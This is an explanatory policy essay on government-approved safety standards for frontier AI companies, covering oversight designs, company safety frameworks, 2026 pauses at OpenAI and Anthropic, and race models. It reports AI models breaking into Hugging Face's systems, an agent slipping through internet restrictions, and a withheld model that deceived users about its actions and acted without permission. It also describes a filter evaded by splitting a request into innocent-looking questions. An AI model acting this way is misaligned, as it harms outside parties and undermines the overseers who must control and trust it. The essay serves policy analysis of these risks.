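# Should frontier AI companies be bound by government-approved safety standards?

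## What would it mean to bind AI companies to outside safety standards?

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train AI models that can help a researcher design a vaccine and might, without precautions, help someone else make a biological weapon. Before releasing such a model, the company adds precautions and then judges, mostly by itself, whether they are good enough. As Hatheway observed in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (2026), the firms that race to ship products also decide whether those products are safe. The question is whether someone outside the company should set the standard for that judgment, check the judgment, or hold the model back until satisfied, and what part government should play.

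Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, and frontier developers are the companies that train them. Laws usually identify these models by the computing power used in training, by cost or by measured capability. A company that builds a narrow system, such as one that reads X-rays, can specify what the system is for and test it for that use. But a frontier model can answer questions on cooking, tax law and virology, and can write and run software, so nobody can list everything users will try. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that most risk-management standards for AI predate such models and address narrow systems.

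A safeguard is any measure that lowers the risk from a model. Developers can train the model to refuse certain requests. They can add a filter, usually a smaller AI system that reads requests and answers and blocks the dangerous ones. They can limit some functions to customers they have vetted. They can also keep the model off outside networks during tests, and secure its weights (the numbers that training produces) so that a thief cannot run a copy without the other safeguards. Companies normally combine several of these measures. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced technology, listed OpenAI's safeguards against biological and chemical misuse of its GPT-5 model: refusal training, classifiers that monitored use in real time, action against individual accounts, and safety identifiers for use through other firms' software. Anthropic's chief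 executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that whether anyone can misuse a model to build a biological or chemical weapon depends on the safeguards its developers put in place and on how they test them.

Most frontier developers have set out how they make these choices in a safety framework, a published policy that links levels of capability to the safeguards the company says it will apply. For example, if tests show that a model could give real help to someone making a biological weapon, the framework may commit the company to stated protections before release. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, introduced the idea in 2023. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) describes such policies as protocols for keeping the risks of the most advanced models at an acceptable level. In an earlier edition comparing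 three policies, METR found conditions for halting development if the safeguards fell short and, in all three, an intention to explore outside oversight.

A safety standard is a stated requirement, from any source, that someone can judge a safeguard against. A safety framework doesn't always meet that definition. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic's framework described its protections as high-level outcomes, without measurable procedures, and that OpenAI's gave only illustrative examples of safeguards. An outsider would have had little basis for judging whether a particular filter complied with either framework.

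The question became urgent in 2026, when models broke into outside computer systems without authorization and some of the companies that built them asked for binding rules. In September, OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory national requirements, as Stanciuc reported in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (2026). Several bills and drafts were circulating in Congress late in the year, but there was no clear consensus on which ideas would make it into a final law, according to an Associated Press report carried by WPXI.

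### Who writes the standard, who checks, and who can stop a release

These proposals are hard to compare because terms like "oversight" and "independent review" can refer to writing the standard, checking whether a company meets it, or, in some proposals, having the authority to stop a release when the company does not. Brundage makes a similar separation in *Standards, Incentives, and Evidence*. He argues that governing frontier AI takes an agreed account of what counts as safe and secure enough, incentives for developers to follow it, and evidence that they do. His incentives go beyond the power to stop a release, since fines, insurance premiums and government purchasing rules can also influence a company.

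Each of the three jobs can exist without the others. A company that publishes precise requirements for its filters but lets no outsider see the test results has a standard with no outside check. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a policy research group, examined a proposal that included a check but no power to stop a release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department body that tests frontier models by agreement with their developers, would have to evaluate each frontier model before release. CAISI could not block the release, and the developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline.

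A government can also have the power to stop a model's release without any known standard for what is allowed. Dean Ball, a former White House staff member, described the US position in June 2026 this way in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*. An executive order had set up testing that was officially voluntary. In practice, he argued, companies now needed permission to release their best models, and nobody, including the administration, knew what they had to do to get it.

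A single scheme can also give the three jobs to three separate bodies. Under a bill proposed by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, government would control the standard, and licensed private organizations would check companies against it and report to CAISI at least twice a year. If one of these organizations found a product too dangerous to release, a state or federal attorney general could ask a court to block it, according to a supporter's account in the Washington Examiner, *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*. Whether the bill "lets private companies regulate AI" therefore depends on which job is meant.

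### Six arrangements and one weak filter

A hypothetical company has just finished a model that knows virology very well. It adds a filter to block requests for help with biological weapons, tests the filter on several thousand plainly worded requests, and finds that it blocks nearly all of them. The filter is weak against a user who splits a weapons project into a long series of ordinary-looking laboratory questions, but the test did not cover that case. The company may be unaware of the weakness, or it may have noticed it and decided the remaining risk is tolerable.

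Under the company's own policy, its staff write the framework and run the test, and its executives decide whether to release the model. If nobody thought of the string of innocent questions, the company releases the model and learns of the problem later, from its own monitoring or from somebody else. If an employee did think of it, the framework may call for delay, but the executives who would have to carry out the delay can also revise the framework without any outsider's agreement.

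In a joint voluntary pledge, several companies publicly make the same promise, often with a government as host. The *Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, made at the 2024 AI Seoul Summit, included internal and external red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave). Part of the attraction is that companies can reassure one another about their safety standards. OpenAI said in *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, 2026, that it makes safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals apply comparable standards. In the example of the imagined filter, the pledge might bring in an outside tester to try the string of questions. The company probably picks that tester, as the White House accord signed by six companies in September 2026 allows, and it still decides what to do with the finding. If it ignores the finding, it harms its reputation, and it might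 also face legal consequences. Londono, in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (2026), raises the possibility that the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, could act against a company that breaks a public promise.

With a duty to publish, the law applies for the first time, but only to what the company discloses. The company must issue a safety framework, and perhaps a summary of its tests, but it still decides whether the filter is good enough. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, an August 2026 comparison by a Washington think tank, found that a required framework is one of four measures that recur in US and foreign legislation on frontier models. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires one. If the company's report is detailed enough, a biologist who reads it might notice that every test request was plainly worded, and say so in public.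 Under a duty to publish, the state can penalize the company for failing to disclose or for making a false statement, but not for having a weak filter that it describes honestly.

Under a compulsory audit, someone outside the company must examine its models or safeguards, whether or not the company would have invited them. An outside body that does this is a third-party assessor, and it counts as an auditor when it judges against a stated standard. What an assessor can find depends heavily on its access. Brundage describes access ranging from shallow tests through the ordinary product to full audits of training data and internal documents. An assessor with only the ordinary product would have to think of the string of questions that gets past the filter unprompted. One with the company's test records could see within an afternoon that nobody had tried those questions. The auditor then reports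 the weakness, and a fine or an order to repair the filter may follow. Unless the law also forbids it, the company can release the model in the meantime.

A power to block models adds that further step. Companies can normally release their models, but an authority can suspend or stop a particular one. In June 2026, Amodei proposed compulsory testing by qualified third parties and an agency able to block or withdraw models that pose unacceptable risk, as reported in The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. The US government had already found one way to block models. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) records a nineteen-day shutdown of Anthropic's frontier models that summer through an export-control order. In the case of the filter, the authority would block or withdraw the model if it learned of the weakness and found it serious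 enough to act on. Otherwise, the model would be released with the weak filter.

Approval before release reverses that default, because the company can't release a model until an outside authority has accepted its safeguards. The company has to argue that its filter is adequate, perhaps with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. In October 2026 Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist whose research underlies modern AI, called for a system modeled on the US Food and Drug Administration, which must approve new medicines before they are sold (Shibu, *He Helped Create Modern AI*, 2026). A reviewer who tries the string of questions will send the company back to repair the filter. A slow reviewer will delay the model even if the filter is sound. A reviewer who repeats the company's own test, with the same plainly worded requests,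 will accept the weak filter, and the model will be released with official approval.

The difference between a power to block and approval before release is therefore what happens when the authority does nothing. Proposals do not always make this clear. OpenAI's request to Congress, as Stanciuc described it, included "pre-deployment evaluation gates", which could mean a compulsory audit or approval before release, depending on whether anyone can prevent the release. Deadlines also blur the distinction. If a company may release its model after thirty days without an answer, the authority has only that long to object, and its consent is no longer strictly necessary.

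The order of the six arrangements also does not determine how demanding the standard is. A company might find it easier to win approval under a standard that requires only "reasonable" filtering than to pass an audit that specifies the string of innocent questions and sets a maximum failure rate.

### What "third-party" and "government-approved" leave open

A "third-party" assessor is any assessor other than the developer. It may be a private auditor, which the developer hires or a regulator assigns. It may be a standards body, which writes common rules for an industry and sometimes tests against them. In September 2026 Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing such a body to test advanced models before deployment, as Rubio-Licht reported in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (2026). Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had proposed one in July, modeled on the Financial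 Industry Regulatory Authority, the private organization that oversees US stockbrokers. The third party may also be a government agency. Third Way's *Check Before Launch*, an August 2026 think-tank paper in favor of compulsory vetting, names both CAISI and independent organizations as candidates for the work.

The choice could change whether the imagined filter passes. A private team may be skilled at tricking filters but not know which laboratory steps are hard for a weapon-maker, because some of that knowledge is secret. OpenAI's *A Blueprint for a Federal Framework* lists access to classified intelligence and expertise in biological defense among the federal capabilities that no private company can replicate. An agency with that knowledge might reject a filter that the private team had approved, or it might lack the staff to test the filter at all.

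"Government-approved" is even less precise, because officials could approve any of three things. They may approve the standard, such as a written requirement that filters withstand strings of innocent-looking questions, and leave each company to apply it. They may instead accredit an auditor, officially recognizing it as competent and independent enough for the work, and leave the auditor to judge the filter. Or they may approve each model's safeguards, in which case they examine the filter on that model before anyone can use the model.

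Some plans use more than one of these. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, would have government do most of the checking at first, because there is not yet an independent private market for it. Under ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, government-approved private firms could gradually take over. ARI's more detailed framework of August 2026 would have government set binding standards on a fixed cycle and eventually assign an accredited verifier to each area of risk. In an emergency, government could also issue orders, subject to prompt court review.

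A buyer or legislator learns very little from the phrase "government-approved" unless it is clear exactly what the government approved. A company could truthfully advertise that its model meets a government-approved standard, and that a government-approved auditor confirmed this, even if no official had ever looked at the filter.

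## How well have companies kept their own safety commitments?

Companies have kept some of their safety commitments even when doing so set back their work. In 2026 OpenAI suspended major training work, and it scrapped the release of a finished model after poor results in its own safety tests. But companies have also loosened or withdrawn commitments. Outsiders often can't tell whether a company has kept a commitment, because the wording is vague and the company holds most of the evidence.

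### From a test result to a release decision

OpenAI calls its safety framework the Preparedness Framework, Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Policy, and Google DeepMind has a Frontier Safety Framework.

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability thresholds, "High" and "Critical", in each of three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. A model reaches High in the first area if it gives someone with basic technical training meaningfully more help than the tools of 2021 did in making a known biological or chemical weapon. It reaches Critical if, for example, it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one.

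OpenAI then runs automated tests on every covered model before release, having decided in advance which scores would suggest that the model has crossed a threshold. It tests a version of the model that almost never refuses, since refusals would hide what the model can do. It treats the results as a lower bound on the model's abilities, because users may later find better ways to draw them out. An internal Safety Advisory Group reads the results and can ask for slower work, such as laboratory studies or tests by outside experts.

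If the model has crossed the High threshold, it needs adequate safeguards before release. Staff write a report that describes the ways the harm could happen, the safeguard against each, how well those safeguards work and how much risk remains. For the imagined virology model, the report should include the string of innocent-looking laboratory questions, if somebody at the company has thought of it. The group then recommends release, further tests or stronger safeguards.

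The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision and can reject the group's advice or decide without it. The company's leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms. A committee of the board can review the decision, and the board can reverse it. Changes to the framework follow the same process, with the group advising and the chief executive deciding.

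The rule for models that reach the Critical threshold is stricter because it applies before anyone plans a release. OpenAI must halt further development of such a model until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. In April 2025 it had not yet specified any, and it said it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that threshold.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (effective July 8, 2026) has similar thresholds but ties them less directly to each release. Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on all its public models and some internal ones. It also publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than earlier ones. Internal experts draft the report. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of the policy, then decide whether the assessment is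 adequate and whether to proceed with development and release.

Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body of trustees, normally learn of the decision afterwards. They must approve the report only if Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risk that other companies' models already create. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy itself, but the board must approve them after consulting the trust.

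### Scoring the promises and the conduct

Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored twelve companies' safety frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). They used 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and published the quotations and reasoning behind each of the 780 scores. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 percent. The median was 18 percent.

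Nuclear operators have had decades to develop their methods, as Stelling and colleagues acknowledge, which explains part of the gap. It can't explain all of it, because an AI company that copied its competitors' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54 percent, three times the median. The difference between the median and this combined best practice was largest in governance, meaning who makes decisions and who checks them, where the scores were 20 and 75 percent. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit.

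No company reached 25 percent on the more basic task of defining how much risk it would accept. Many thresholds used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition, and most companies wrote that they "may consider" major steps such as a pause, or would take them "as appropriate". Such promises are hard to break because almost any decision is consistent with them. The online critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* similarly argued that the 2025 version wasn't much of a commitment because its sections on safeguards generally gave no required level of assurance.

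A company's score for its written safety framework is weak evidence of how it behaves. Stelling and colleagues list this among the limits of their study, along with having checked only whether a commitment was present, not how good it was. A company may be careful but write little down, or it may ignore an impressive framework or change it later. Anthropic changed its pause pledge a few months after the scoring.

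In 2023, companies made voluntary commitments on AI to the White House. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored their actions against a rubric, using public information. OpenAI came first with 83 percent and Apple last with 13 percent. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, all scored at least 60 percent.

These scores are also hard to interpret. The commitments were often too vague to establish what would satisfy them, and nobody had set up a way to monitor the companies or inform the public. More than two years later, it was still highly uncertain what many companies had done. A low score might mean that a company did little, or that it did more than it disclosed.

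OpenAI scored 83 percent in one study, but no framework scored above 34 percent in the other. The two results are compatible because a company can fulfill most of a loose public pledge and still have a framework that falls far short of practice in the nuclear industry. Anyone who cites either result as a company's "safety score" should say whether it measures compliance with the pledge or the quality of the framework.

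Evidence from inside a company is rarer. In October 2024, Anthropic published a review of its first year under its safety policy (Anthropic, 2026). It reported that it had finished one round of tests three days late. Some tests omitted basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and tests in one area were not designed to establish the safety margin the policy called for. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk.

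These lapses do sound minor, and Anthropic deserves some credit for publishing them. In response, it extended the interval between tests from three months to six. It also replaced the fixed safety margin with a more general requirement because, it said, nobody could yet calculate such a margin with confidence. Both changes may have been sensible, but Anthropic itself decided that the requirements it had missed were too rigid.

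### How Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause

Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organization GovAI. A later version of the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from May 2025, still allowed Anthropic to deploy a model only if it was far enough below the next threshold or if the safeguards required above that threshold were already in place.

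Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, removed the unconditional pledge. In announcing the change, Anthropic (2026) said it wanted to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent and accountable. The main reason given in the policy is that the overall danger depends on every developer, so if a careful company stops while others continue, the companies with the weakest protections set the pace and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research.

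Anthropic's policy now separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic writes of the industry recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally." The two lists can differ greatly. For models that could replace scarce experts in developing new biological weapons, the policy recommends that the industry adopt protections that even well-funded attackers, including those trying to steal the model, would be unlikely to defeat. Anthropic itself plans to apply protections at least as strong as its existing ones to a wider range of uses, and to advise policymakers on how to detect such threats early.

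Anthropic still has a duty to delay in two situations, both limited to models that can automate or dramatically accelerate AI research. In the first, Anthropic has such a model, or will very soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It must delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument, and it must delay until its own protections match theirs.

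Anthropic's policy contains no promise to delay if one serious competitor has a comparable model and poor safeguards, which is the case that worries Anthropic most. Anthropic clarified in April 2026 that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks a pause is appropriate, but a company with no published policy has the same freedom. Anthropic also says in the policy that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases.

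Anthropic's reasoning is partly convincing. A pledge that a company expects to abandon under pressure misleads the people who rely on it, and the new version adds regular reports in which Anthropic has to explain why it thinks the benefits of its models justify the risks. But Anthropic acknowledged that the situation it feared, in which it paused while less careful rivals moved ahead, had not yet arisen. It withdrew the promise because it expected that keeping it would put it at a disadvantage, which is the situation in which the promise would have affected its decisions.

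Stelling and colleagues had raised a wider objection before the change. Several companies already measured risk relative to their competitors, which could let standards weaken across the industry, with each company citing the others as justification.

OpenAI has a clause of this kind. If another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements in that area. It must first rigorously confirm what the rival has done and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

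These conditions are stricter than a general permission to match competitors, and the duty to announce the change would alert outsiders. But the minimum set by the last condition depends on the rival's safeguards. If the rival has almost no protection against biological misuse, OpenAI could weaken its own filter considerably and still be the more protective of the two. Rivals' conduct can also affect the decision less visibly, because the Safety Advisory Group considers the risk that other companies' models already pose, among other factors, when it judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient.

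### OpenAI's pauses and the model it withheld

The best evidence that a company will restrain itself is OpenAI's conduct in the summer and autumn of 2026. During a test in July, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then stopped using frontier models in its research clusters for any work that could run code or reach the internet, and resumed that work only after checking it case by case.

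On August 7, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model it had not yet released (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). It paused all work on Astra that did not meet new security requirements, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

OpenAI then began a broader pause. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on August 18, gave both the break-in and the Astra results as reasons for concern. OpenAI had suspended reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release for two weeks. In this stage of training, a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold. The new requirements had caused significant costs and delays to frontier research,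 according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* quotes Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, as saying that people could not proceed until their work met the requirements, however long that took.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the pause was in line with the company's commitment to intervene when capabilities outpace its ability to make models safe, according to EdexLive's *OpenAI pauses some frontier AI training as model capabilities accelerate*. An outsider would have trouble checking this against the framework's rule on halting development of a Critical model. OpenAI had said only that it could not rule out Critical capability, and Astra work that met the new security requirements could continue. Whether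 OpenAI complied depends on whether doubt alone triggers the rule and, if it does, whether those requirements amounted to safeguards of a Critical standard. OpenAI decided both questions itself, and in September it released the model as GPT-6 Astra.

Later that month OpenAI paused training on its most capable models after an agent got through a gap in its internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot. A week later it canceled the release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by the blogger thezvi, gives the reasons by quoting the Wall Street Journal's interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. The model was more deceptive than its predecessor and was not always honest with users about what it had done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission and sometimes turned to outside tools even when this might be unsafe.

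The canceled release is the clearest case of restraint before harm. Internal testers found the problem, and the company gave up a flagship product before any customer had used it. The case is weaker evidence that a company will put safety ahead of its commercial interests, because a model that lies about its work is a bad product as well as a dangerous one. Altman described the decision as part of the normal course of business, because the model would not have been good for users. OpenAI also planned to build future models on the same base. Safety and commercial interest would conflict more sharply over a model that customers loved but that also gave real help to a weapon-maker.

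The training pauses are harder to classify. The August pause followed harm to another company, but it also followed the test results for Astra, which had played no part in the break-in, so it was partly a precaution. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that OpenAI said the changes were not solely a response to the Hugging Face incident. The September pause followed a containment failure, but that failure was a query to a public chatbot, which is far less serious than a break-in.

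The timing of these failures also exposes a weakness in frameworks that concentrate on release. Free Press Journal reported that an unreleased model had broken into Hugging Face, and that Anthropic had found evidence that its own models breached real systems during evaluations. OpenAI's 2025 framework applied its strictest development rules only at the Critical threshold. It required security controls during development for models that had reached High, such as isolated workloads and restricted networks, but set no measurable level of performance for those controls. An outsider therefore can't easily tell whether a model's escape from a test would breach the framework or be a failure the framework allowed for.

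OpenAI tightened its practice soon after the break-in, which harmed another company. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on November 18, says that a model must now pass a safety review before moving from research to internal use, and again before public release. It also says that the responsible approach is to train frontier models without live internet access, and that the break-in showed why OpenAI should not rely only on sandboxing (confining a model to a closed environment).

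### Acting alone

A company can move faster than any legislature. OpenAI announced its doubts about Astra the day after forming them, and within days it had stopped the work that didn't meet its new requirements. It didn't need a new law or an agency's agreement, and its engineers already knew which systems to shut down.

The company's own engineers can also write rules in great technical detail. Under OpenAI's new monitoring system, classifiers inspect a model's internal activity each time it produces a token, a small unit of text. Other AI systems investigate anything suspicious, and OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes. If the alert suggests a serious security violation, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. Help Net Security reported that the system adds an estimated 20 percent to the computing cost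 of the activity it monitors. A regulator would have struggled to write such a rule in advance, and the rule might need revision within months.

Companies can also try ideas that nobody yet knows how to require. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 28, 2026, proposed preparing structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. OpenAI admitted that full safety cases were still a goal, because each new level of capability makes models harder to reason about than aircraft or nuclear plants. Anthropic calls its plan to have outside experts review its Risk Reports an experiment, since no established organizations or procedures exist for such work.

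Anthropic and OpenAI have to accept little outside judgment under their own policies. Anthropic has to commission one of those reviews only if the trust asks for it, or if the report covers a model past the threshold for automated AI research and the public version leaves out important information. Reviewers cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic, and they can publish their disagreements. Another outside firm checks about once a year whether Anthropic followed its procedures, but not whether its decisions were sound. OpenAI's framework allows for outside testing of safeguards if the company decides that a release warrants it and good testers are available. Neither company has to follow the outsiders' advice.

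The commitments also change often. Anthropic published nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in 2026. OpenAI (2026) said in May that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. By August it was rewriting the framework, as its models approached or crossed the thresholds. At the end of September it was still working on a framework to codify its new training practices, and none of the posts on its *Safety* news page from October 7 to November 9 included a new version.

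Companies need to revise their policies when the technology changes this fast, and several of these changes made the policies stricter. But a company that can revise its rules in a week can also weaken them that quickly. Anthropic concludes in its own policy that the best way to carry out its industry-wide recommendations is probably for third parties to govern all the relevant developers and decide which safety arguments are good enough.

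## What changes when a rule covers every company?

Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause mainly because its rivals had made no such pledge, so it would have fallen behind by keeping its own. A rule that covers every company removes that reason, provided somebody enforces it and it applies to all competing companies.

### A game with two companies

Suppose two companies are about to release competing models. Each can keep a costly safeguard, such as a strong filter that takes an extra month to test, or drop it and release sooner. The table shows one company's profit, using invented numbers.

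| | Rival keeps its safeguard | Rival drops it |
|---|---|---|
| Company keeps its safeguard | 60 | 20 |
| Company drops it | 90 | 40 |

If the rival keeps its safeguard, the company earns 60 by keeping its own and 90 by dropping it, because it then reaches customers first. If the rival drops its safeguard, the company earns 20 by keeping its own and 40 by dropping it. The company therefore earns more by dropping its safeguard, whatever the rival does. The rival reasons the same way, so both drop their safeguards and earn 40 each, although each would have earned 60 if both had kept them. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

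Each company still gains 30 by breaking a promise to stay careful, so a promise doesn't solve the problem. A large enough fine can remove that gain. Suppose the law requires the safeguard, and inspectors have a 25 percent chance of catching a company that drops it. A company that cheats then pays, on average, a quarter of the fine. That quarter must be more than 30 to outweigh the gain, so the fine must exceed 120, which is more than the 90 the company earns by cheating.

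With a smaller fine, between 80 and 120, a company still gains by cheating if its rival is careful, but not if its rival is careless. Each company then does best by doing the opposite of the other, so the likely result is one model with the safeguard and one without.

The necessary fine also depends on how often inspectors catch cheats. If they catch half, any fine over 60 is enough, but if they catch one in twenty, the fine must exceed 600. A very large fine deters only a company that could pay it. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) reports little evidence that the major AI developers would be unable to pay for harm they caused, but a start-up might be. Brundage would like federal fines for violating specific safety and security standards, combined with incentives for companies to report their mistakes honestly. The incentives matter because a company that is fined for every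 error it admits will soon admit fewer, and inspectors will catch less.

### A race to build the first powerful AI

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a more general version of this problem. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability level, drawn at random between zero and a maximum called µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.8, it has an 80 percent chance of success and a 20 percent chance of causing a disaster.

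Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. The value of a rival's success depends on enmity, or *e*. At zero enmity a team doesn't mind who wins, and at an enmity of 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Capabilities range from 0 to a maximum of µ. A team gains at most one point by abandoning all its precautions, which is decisive if µ is 0.5 but matters little if µ is 10.

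In a Nash equilibrium, no team would gain by changing its choice alone. In the simplest case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety slightly, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by µ, and winning in a rival's place is worth the team's safety level times *e*. But lower safety also raises the risk of disaster if the team wins, and with *n* teams, each wins one race in *n* on average. The gain and the added risk balance at a safety level of µ/(*en*), or at total safety if that figure is above 1. Below total safety, doubling the number of teams halves the safety level.

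Teams that know more take greater risks. With an enmity of 1 and µ set at 2, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

A team that knows it is weak will cut its precautions to compensate. If everyone's capability is public, the leader also cuts precautions whenever the second team is close behind. Halving the enmity between five teams that know nobody's capability, including their own, reduces the chance of disaster from 60 to 20 percent. One exception to the general results is that adding teams can reduce the danger when teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking for winning (a high µ), because a weak and therefore reckless team is less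 likely to win.

The percentages come from assumed values of µ and *e* rather than evidence about companies, and the race differs from the industry in several ways. The race ends once, with one winner, and only the winner's precautions matter, whereas frontier developers release one model after another, several of them prosper at once, and a model from the company in third place can still do harm. The teams in the race also choose only once, so they can't respond to one another. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that their model of the race is simple and suggest refinements, including a race that develops over time.

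That last refinement can reverse the finding about information. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, studied two firms that continually choose how fast to develop and can see and answer each other's progress. In their game, secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain. A firm whose progress becomes visible only after a delay can build a larger lead before its rival reacts, so it is more tempted to abandon restraint. Their game is the better guide to whether a common rule should make companies disclose their progress, because it is closer to the industry of 2026, in which companies study every rival release and keep stronger models in-house.

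### When safety pays without a rule

Real companies may face different profits from those in the invented game. Customers might pay more for a safer model, and a careful company would keep its safeguard whatever its rival did if this added more than 30 to its profit. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) analyzes one way this can happen. Firms that build products on another company's model bear some of the cost when it misbehaves, so the provider can charge them more for a safer model. Competition among those firms generally raises the provider's investment in safety.

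Customer demand works best against faults that hurt the paying customer. A bank will pay for a model that doesn't invent account balances, but it has much less reason to pay for a filter that stops another customer from getting help with a pathogen. The game therefore describes catastrophic misuse better than it describes everyday reliability.

Customers may also leave a company when they discover that it has been careless. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) models a game in which a team that skips precautions may be found out in any round, and then earns nothing because nobody adopts its product. With the invented profits, a company facing a careful rival would keep its safeguard if dropping it carried more than a one-in-three chance of losing the entire profit of 90. But somebody has to discover the carelessness, and few customers would notice a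 filter that fails only against a long series of innocent-looking laboratory questions.

An accident could also hurt every company, including the one that caused it. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* warns that an "AI Three Mile Island", named after the American nuclear accident of 1979, could devastate the whole sector. This risk makes companies more careful, though perhaps not careful enough. Suppose each dropped safeguard adds an expected loss of 15 to both companies. A company still gains by dropping its own, by 15 if its rival keeps its safeguard and by 5 if its rival doesn't, because the other company bears half the damage. Both drop their safeguards, and each ends up with 10. The expected loss to each company from a dropped safeguard would have to exceed 30 for keeping the safeguard to be the better choice in both cases.

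Fudenberg and Koh found a similar pattern. Both firms race when the risk of a shared disaster is low, restraint is the only equilibrium when the risk is high, and either can happen in between. Faster progress in safety research and more patience about profits both favor restraint. Self-interested companies could therefore slow down without government intervention, but only if they believe the danger to themselves is high. The firms in their model count only their own lost profits as the cost of a disaster, so they may keep racing at a level of risk that the public would reject.

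Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimated how much one company can achieve by holding back alone. In the starting case, three competing labs each spend half their computing power on making models more capable, and the chance of catastrophe is 75 percent. The 75 percent figure comes from another group's illustrative scenario and is not a forecast. If one lab cuts this research almost to nothing, its rivals reduce theirs from 50 percent of their computing power to 35 percent, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57 percent. If a rule imposes the same cut on all three labs, the chance falls to 6 percent, so one lab acting alone achieves about a quarter of the reduction that the rule does.

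The rule in this comparison limits the speed of research, unlike most proposed safety standards. When Gan instead left speed unlimited and raised the share of computing power each lab devoted to safety from 5 to 25 percent, the chance of catastrophe fell only to 54 percent, partly because the labs responded by racing faster. The model probably exaggerates how hard companies race, since its labs earn nothing from serving customers in the meantime. Still, the result suggests that companies may offset part of the benefit of better safeguards by taking more risks elsewhere.

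### The White House accord

A joint voluntary pledge lies between acting alone and obeying a common law. Each signatory has some reason to expect the others to take care, but no authority can punish one that breaks its promise. Seven companies made such commitments to the White House in July 2023 and eight more followed in September, according to Akin Gump's *White House Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional AI Companies* (2023). The commitments included internal and external testing before release.

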